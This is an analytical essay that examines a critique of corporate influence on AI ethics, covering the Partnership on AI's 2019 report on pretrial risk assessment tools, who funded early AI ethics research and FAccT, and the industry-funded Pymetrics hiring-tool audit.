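
The Partnership released its report on 26 April 2019. By then California had put S.B. 10 on hold, because a repeal campaign paid for by the bail bonds industry had put the law on the 2020 ballot. The Partnership had widened the report's scope from California to the whole country and set out ten requirements that courts and legislatures should meet before using the tools any further.

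This report is almost certainly what the essay calls the "final version" of the statement. To show how the staff responded to criticism, Ochigame quotes a sentence saying many experts suggest that nobody can justly be detained on a risk score alone "without an individualized hearing". The announcement that accompanied the report, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (Partnership on AI, 2019), contains the same sentence with two words transposed. It also contains, word for word, the essay's list of the topics covered by the statement.

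Ochigame calls the sentence a "meek concession" that it might be too soon to imprison people based on software alone, without a judge. But the sentence before it in the announcement is much stronger. In it, the Partnership says an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted considered current tools "not ready for decisions to incarcerate human beings". The Partnership also recommends that policymakers either avoid using the tools for such decisions or find ways to meet the ten requirements. Ochigame's essay mentions neither the experts' view nor this recommendation.

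Even in the quoted sentence, the Partnership asked for more than Ochigame acknowledges. It linked the sentence to a statement by 115 civil rights and technology groups, which wanted detention to follow from evidentiary hearings. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* describes such a hearing as thorough and adversarial, with rigorous safeguards for the accused, which is far more than a judge approving a score.

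The report itself is severely critical of the tools. Its first requirement is that training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict, and the Partnership on AI said that meeting a proper standard for this alone would take major new data collection. Other requirements forbid combining the risks of missing court and of rearrest in one score, and rule out proprietary tools whose makers use trade secrecy to prevent inspection. The Partnership did not believe that any existing tool would meet proper standards on all ten requirements. It cited one study of a tool with five risk levels. Only 35% of defendants at the highest level missed court or were rearrested before trial, though a judge might reasonably have taken that level to mean 80% or more.

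Two passages come close to Ochigame's own argument. In one, the Partnership says policymakers should, where they can, compare the tools with other reforms as well as with judges' existing decisions. This answers the complaint that it treated bail as a purely technical problem. In the other, it reports that many members feared officials would set standards "with the aim of being easy to meet" and then keep using the tools without considering alternatives.

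There is still a case for the word "meek", because the report states its central finding more cautiously than the announcement does. The report says most of the experts thought the tools were not ready to help with detention decisions "without the use of an individualized hearing", a qualification the announcement omits. Under that wording, a court could keep using a score as long as it also held a hearing. The Partnership also said its members disagreed on whether better tools could ever justify detention without a hearing, and it called setting standards "essential work" because so many governments were already buying the tools.

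The Partnership on AI's position on hearings was mild enough that it could cite Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy behind a risk assessment tool called the Public Safety Assessment, as agreeing with aspects of it. The Leadership Conference, by contrast, wanted states to end cash bail and release most people before trial without using any such tools.

The phrase is unfair to what the Partnership published. Of Ochigame's three regulatory possibilities, the Partnership offered lawmakers a choice between a restrictive rule and a demanding version of a moderate one, while the Media Lab researchers wanted only the restrictive rule. The essay's criticism may well have been fair to the December draft. If so, the text improved a good deal in four months, and Ochigame acknowledges that the staff changed it in response to criticism. Dissenting members then had at least some influence, which weakens the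 argument that they could achieve nothing by staying.

The case also fits poorly with the essay's theory of motive. Ochigame explains that the Partnership's major companies could accept the concession because none of them sold pretrial risk assessment tools. But this also means that they had little direct reason to weaken the statement. They may have had an indirect reason, since a body that supported banning one unreliable algorithm would find it harder to oppose a ban on facial recognition, a much larger market in which, according to Ochigame, all five founding companies operated. Ochigame hints at this when comparing the two markets, but none of the emails quoted in the essay shows a company asking for softer language.

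The complaint about power gained some support in October 2020, when Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership, saying it had not found that the organisation changed its member companies' attitudes. Ochigame had urged the Media Lab to take roughly the same course two years earlier, though his proposal also included the counter-alliance.

Risk assessment tools may also confer legitimacy in the courtroom, where companies have little to do with it. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically to handle competing pressures on their decisions. Esthappan suggests that the tools may lend judges legitimacy, but that the tools' measurement errors may also undermine it. Green, in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, argues that the tools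 leave officials plenty of discretion and are a poor way to challenge the legitimacy of incarceration. Both papers support the researchers' worry that a score can make a detention look more objective than it is.

California's voters rejected S.B. 10 in November 2020, so the statewide requirement to use the tools never took effect. The result is little evidence of what voters thought of algorithms, because the bail industry had paid for the referendum to save its business. The vote also left in place cash bail, which the Media Lab researchers, the Partnership and the civil rights groups had all wanted replaced.

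## Who paid for AI ethics research, and what the money shows

The broadest claim in Ochigame's essay is that the whole field of AI ethics was "conjured by a corporate lobby". If companies created the field, their money should appear early in its history. Some of it does, but the largest early gifts came from two technology investors and a foundation.

### The Media Lab's member companies

Companies pay an annual fee to be members of the Media Lab. *The Problems at MIT and its Media Lab Are Deeper Than Jeffrey* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2019), a Fortune newsletter, cited a New York Times Magazine report that members paid at least $250,000 a year and supplied most of the lab's budget. The fee is plausible. According to *MIT Reports to the President 2019–2020*, the lab started that year with about 80 members and received about $23 million from them, or nearly $290,000 each on average. But members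 did not supply most of the budget that year, or in the years covered by the 2016–2017 and 2018–2019 editions of the same report.

| Year to 30 June | Lab's budget | From members | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $73 million | $30 million | 42% |
| 2019 | $82 million | $28 million | 34% |
| 2020 | $78 million | $23 million | 30% |

Google and IBM were members of the Media Lab in both 2017 and 2019, while Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon appeared on neither year's member list. At the minimum fee, Google and IBM together would have paid $500,000 in 2019, less than 1% of the lab's budget. Intel, Salesforce and Twitter were also members, but so were ExxonMobil, Nike and the LEGO Group, which had much less at stake in AI regulation.

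According to the MIT Media Lab's 2026 description of membership, a company that pays the fee gets royalty-free rights to whatever the lab creates while it is a member, invitations to two meetings a year, and opportunities to recruit students. At the higher tier it can also place an employee in a research group. A lab that needs dozens of companies to renew has a reason not to offend them, but the Media Lab sometimes did. Its Gender Shades study had criticised facial analysis software from IBM, a paying member. In 2019 the lab's researchers examined how the companies in that study had responded, and also tested Amazon's software.

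Surprisingly, Ochigame does not mention the membership fees, the best-documented company money at the lab. The essay relies instead on Ito's dealings with executives and investors, such as his exchange with David Siegel, and on his frequent contact with the people running new AI ethics institutes. Ochigame writes that current or former technology executives head most of these institutes, but the examples show real ties to industry through company researchers and funding, not executives. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, had a Microsoft researcher as director and started with a Microsoft grant. Another Microsoft researcher co-founded New York University's AI Now Institute, which took money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind.

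### The AI ethics fund

The AI ethics fund matters more to Ochigame's argument because it paid for work well beyond MIT. When the fund started in January 2017, Omidyar Network (2017) listed five donors. Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and civic projects, committed $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each. The two technology investors accounted for 74% of the $27 million and Knight for 19%. These figures support Ochigame's statement that most of the money came from Omidyar and Hoffman, but not the earlier statement that Knight "largely" supported the fund.

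None of the Partnership on AI's five founding companies was among the donors. The closest connection was Hoffman's to Microsoft, which had completed its $26 billion purchase of LinkedIn a month before the fund started, as GeekWire noted. Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in March 2017, after he had committed the money. A Microsoft director has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI, but Ochigame offers no evidence that Microsoft asked Hoffman to give or that he gave on its behalf.

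The donors kept some control over the money. Hoffman, Omidyar Network and Knight sat on the board that distributed awards, along with the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* contrasted the fund with "industry-driven" efforts and said that no open call for proposals was planned. A small group of donors and academics could therefore choose whom to support without a public competition.

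MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* describes the fund's first grants, announced later in 2017. The Media Lab and Berkman Klein received $5.9 million (78%) for work on the media, criminal justice and self-driving vehicles. Both institutions were on the board that awarded the grants, a plain conflict of interest, although the fund had named them as its anchor institutions from the start. The other $1.7 million went to seven organisations, including AI Now, Data & Society and research centres in Hong Kong, Rio de Janeiro and Cambridge, England.

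The stated aim was to strengthen the voice of civil society in the development of AI. Giving most of the money to two wealthy universities was an odd way to do that, but some of the smaller grants suited the aim well. Access Now, the digital rights group that later left the Partnership, planned to work with regulators on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, and to write guidelines that protected users' rights. Data & Society planned to study the human labour behind intelligent systems, partly to help governments regulate them. A lobby trying to avoid binding law would be unlikely to choose either project. The criminal justice money probably also supported some of the Media Lab research that led Ochigame's colleagues to oppose pretrial risk assessment tools.

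A grant to the organisers of the FAT ML workshop fits Ochigame's argument better. They planned a conference on "concrete, technical approaches" to fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The conference, now called FAccT, first met in February 2018. Ochigame notes that Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored it as well.

### The companies' other links to the field

According to The Intercept, the fund's first director had been Google's "global public policy lead" for AI. That job is more telling than a past research job at a technology firm, because public policy staff deal with governments on their company's behalf. The appointment shows that the fund trusted someone with that background, but not that the director continued to serve Google's interests.

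Companies also paid for AI ethics research directly. In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for a centre in Munich, and in March Amazon and the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. The two sums together slightly exceed the whole AI ethics fund, although Ochigame does not give Amazon's share of the $20 million. Both came after the field already had a conference and several institutes, so they are evidence that companies helped it grow.

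For the field's beginnings, Ochigame relies on Cynthia Dwork, who said Microsoft encouraged her research so that its advertising service would stay "free of regulatory problems". But the United States already had laws against discrimination, and obeying them is also a way to avoid regulatory problems. Dwork's account is therefore good evidence that Microsoft had a commercial reason to support research on fairness, but weaker evidence that it hoped the research would prevent new laws.

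Ochigame's last example is the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon and recommended a set of AI ethics principles on 1 November 2019. Eric Schmidt chaired the board, and executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook sat on it. The board cited AI ethics groups at Google, Microsoft and IBM, as well as academics whom the AI ethics fund had sponsored. It avoided the word "fairness" because of a Pentagon mantra "that fights should not be fair", and it accepted that some systems would be "permissibly and justifiably biased" to target enemy combatants more successfully.

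The phrase is less objectionable than it sounds, since a weapon ought to distinguish combatants from everyone else. Ochigame's better objection is that the Pentagon's idea of ethics leaves no room for options such as prohibiting drones for targeted killing. Ochigame makes the same complaint about facial recognition, where talk of bias displaces talk of a ban. The status of the principles is now unclear because, according to Defense One (2026), the AI strategy that the department issued in January 2026 does not mention ethical use.

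### Rival histories of the field

The FAT ML workshop was older than both the fund and the Partnership. Phan and colleagues date the first one to 2014, three years before its organisers received their grant. In August 2014, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst released an article on how big data could produce discrimination that the law would recognise. The fund helped turn the workshop into a larger conference, but the organisers had already chosen its subject.

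Some of the first researchers in the field, however, worked for Microsoft, a company that Ochigame criticises. Dwork was there when she did her first work on fairness, and so was Kate Crawford when she published an influential article on hidden biases in big data in 2013. The early dates therefore don't prove that the field was independent of industry, even though the corporate lobby of 2016 did not yet exist.

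Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, mainly credits civil rights groups, academics and journalists with leading the movement. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that they came together because they believed technology should serve justice as well as profit, and that companies later co-opted the movement under names such as AI ethics and responsible AI. Narayanan also observes that algorithmic fairness is much older as an idea than as a movement, citing Ochigame's own "The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness" (2020). Ochigame's later history is hard to reconcile with the word "conjured", unless the word refers only to the recent field and its funding.

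Narayanan also explains the field's preoccupation with bias without relying on corporate money. Computer scientists liked fairness because they could turn it into a clean mathematical problem. Legal scholars could apply existing discrimination law to new cases. Journalists found that readers grasped unequal treatment at once, as when the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that a criminal risk tool wrongly flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Because each group had its own reason to focus on disparities, the field might have developed in much the same way without the companies.

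But Narayanan agrees with Ochigame about much of what happened next. Companies found fairness less threatening than calls for systemic reform, and reduced the criticism to vague principles, technical adjustments and self-regulation. Narayanan concludes that the movement has done little to prevent harm, though it did persuade or force some companies to fix discriminatory systems. He adds that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. This is also a problem for Ochigame, whose essay depends on the idea that they do.

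The growth of the field fits both histories. Green (2021), introducing the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, two of which dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Green describes the wider growth of technology ethics as a response to a series of scandals. During those years, companies had more reason to promote ethics and critics had more to criticise.

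### Topics and findings

Even where companies did pay, the funding alone does not show that researchers changed their findings. Severe critics of the industry worked at both of the fund's anchor institutions. Green's special issue came out of a working group that met weekly at Berkman Klein from 2017 to 2020, and he argues in his own article that companies use the language of ethics "to defuse criticism and resist government regulation". Ochigame developed a very similar thesis inside Ito's group, and the lab's researchers publicly opposed the bail tools while Ito was still director.

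A funder can influence a field by choosing its topics while leaving the results to the researchers. Tobacco companies did this with cancer research. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) summarises historical work showing that the industry paid for research on subjects such as heredity and cancer. Even if the scientists were honest and their results correct, the industry's lawyers could cite the work as independent evidence that the link between smoking and lung disease was uncertain. Funding may also affect results. Reviews of drug trials have found that company sponsorship is strongly associated with published findings that favour the sponsor.

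Hiring software shows how asking a narrow research question might help a technology company. Vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. One video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool like that could treat men and women equally and still be useless to an employer and demeaning to applicants, so a study that accurately measured only its bias would make it look better than it is.

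Young and colleagues examined one such case by closely reading a paper from the 2021 FAccT conference and reviewing the conference's sponsors, organisers and rules. In the paper, researchers at Northeastern University audited a hiring tool made by the company Pymetrics, which funded the university team and set the criteria for the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, and one of the academic authors sat on the conference's executive committee when the paper was accepted.

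The audit applied the "four-fifths" rule from American employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If half of the male applicants pass, at least 40% of the women should. The tool met this standard, but Young and colleagues objected that the researchers had accepted the company's definition of fairness, and that Pymetrics could then market the product as "independently audited".

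The auditors had disclosed their funding and the limits on their work, and they wrote that Pymetrics had not altered their methods or results. Young and colleagues did not show that any result was wrong. They thought the paper was unlikely to have appeared if the audit had gone badly, which is reasonable but speculative. Timing is also a problem for their claim about marketing, because the company post they cite dates from May 2020, the year before the conference. The case is a persuasive example of a company choosing the research question. But Young and colleagues selected this one paper for its conflicts of interest, so it can't show how common such papers were.

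Young and colleagues' review of the conference does show how close it was to industry. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sony. Companies made up about half of the sponsors the review lists, with five of 11 in 2019 and six of 11 in 2021 if OpenAI counts as a company. The rest were mostly foundations. The review describes companies as the main sponsors, and they may have provided most of the money, but the lists omit amounts. All of the Partnership's five founders except Amazon sponsored the 2021 conference.

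FAccT nevertheless published this attack on itself, and in 2022 it introduced more detailed rules on disclosing funding. Young and colleagues disclosed that one of them had recently interned at Microsoft Research and that they knew the founder of a Pymetrics competitor.

A 2021 study found that a large majority of AI ethics faculty in leading American computer science departments had received money from large technology companies. In an anonymous survey of 60 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, published in 2022, one respondent said that people working in industry avoided some questions or found them difficult to ask. This response suggests how industry money might limit the choice of research topics. Neither study compares the topics of funded and unfunded researchers, which would test Ochigame's claim more directly.

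Companies have more power over researchers they employ. Young and colleagues write that Google tried to censor *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper critical of its business co-written by Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics research. Gebru said in December 2020 that Google had fired her. Phan and colleagues use her treatment to argue that companies value ethics research only while it does not challenge their business models. Gebru's case is stronger evidence of interference than anything Ochigame reports about university grants, but Ochigame's charge is mainly about universities, not companies' own staff.
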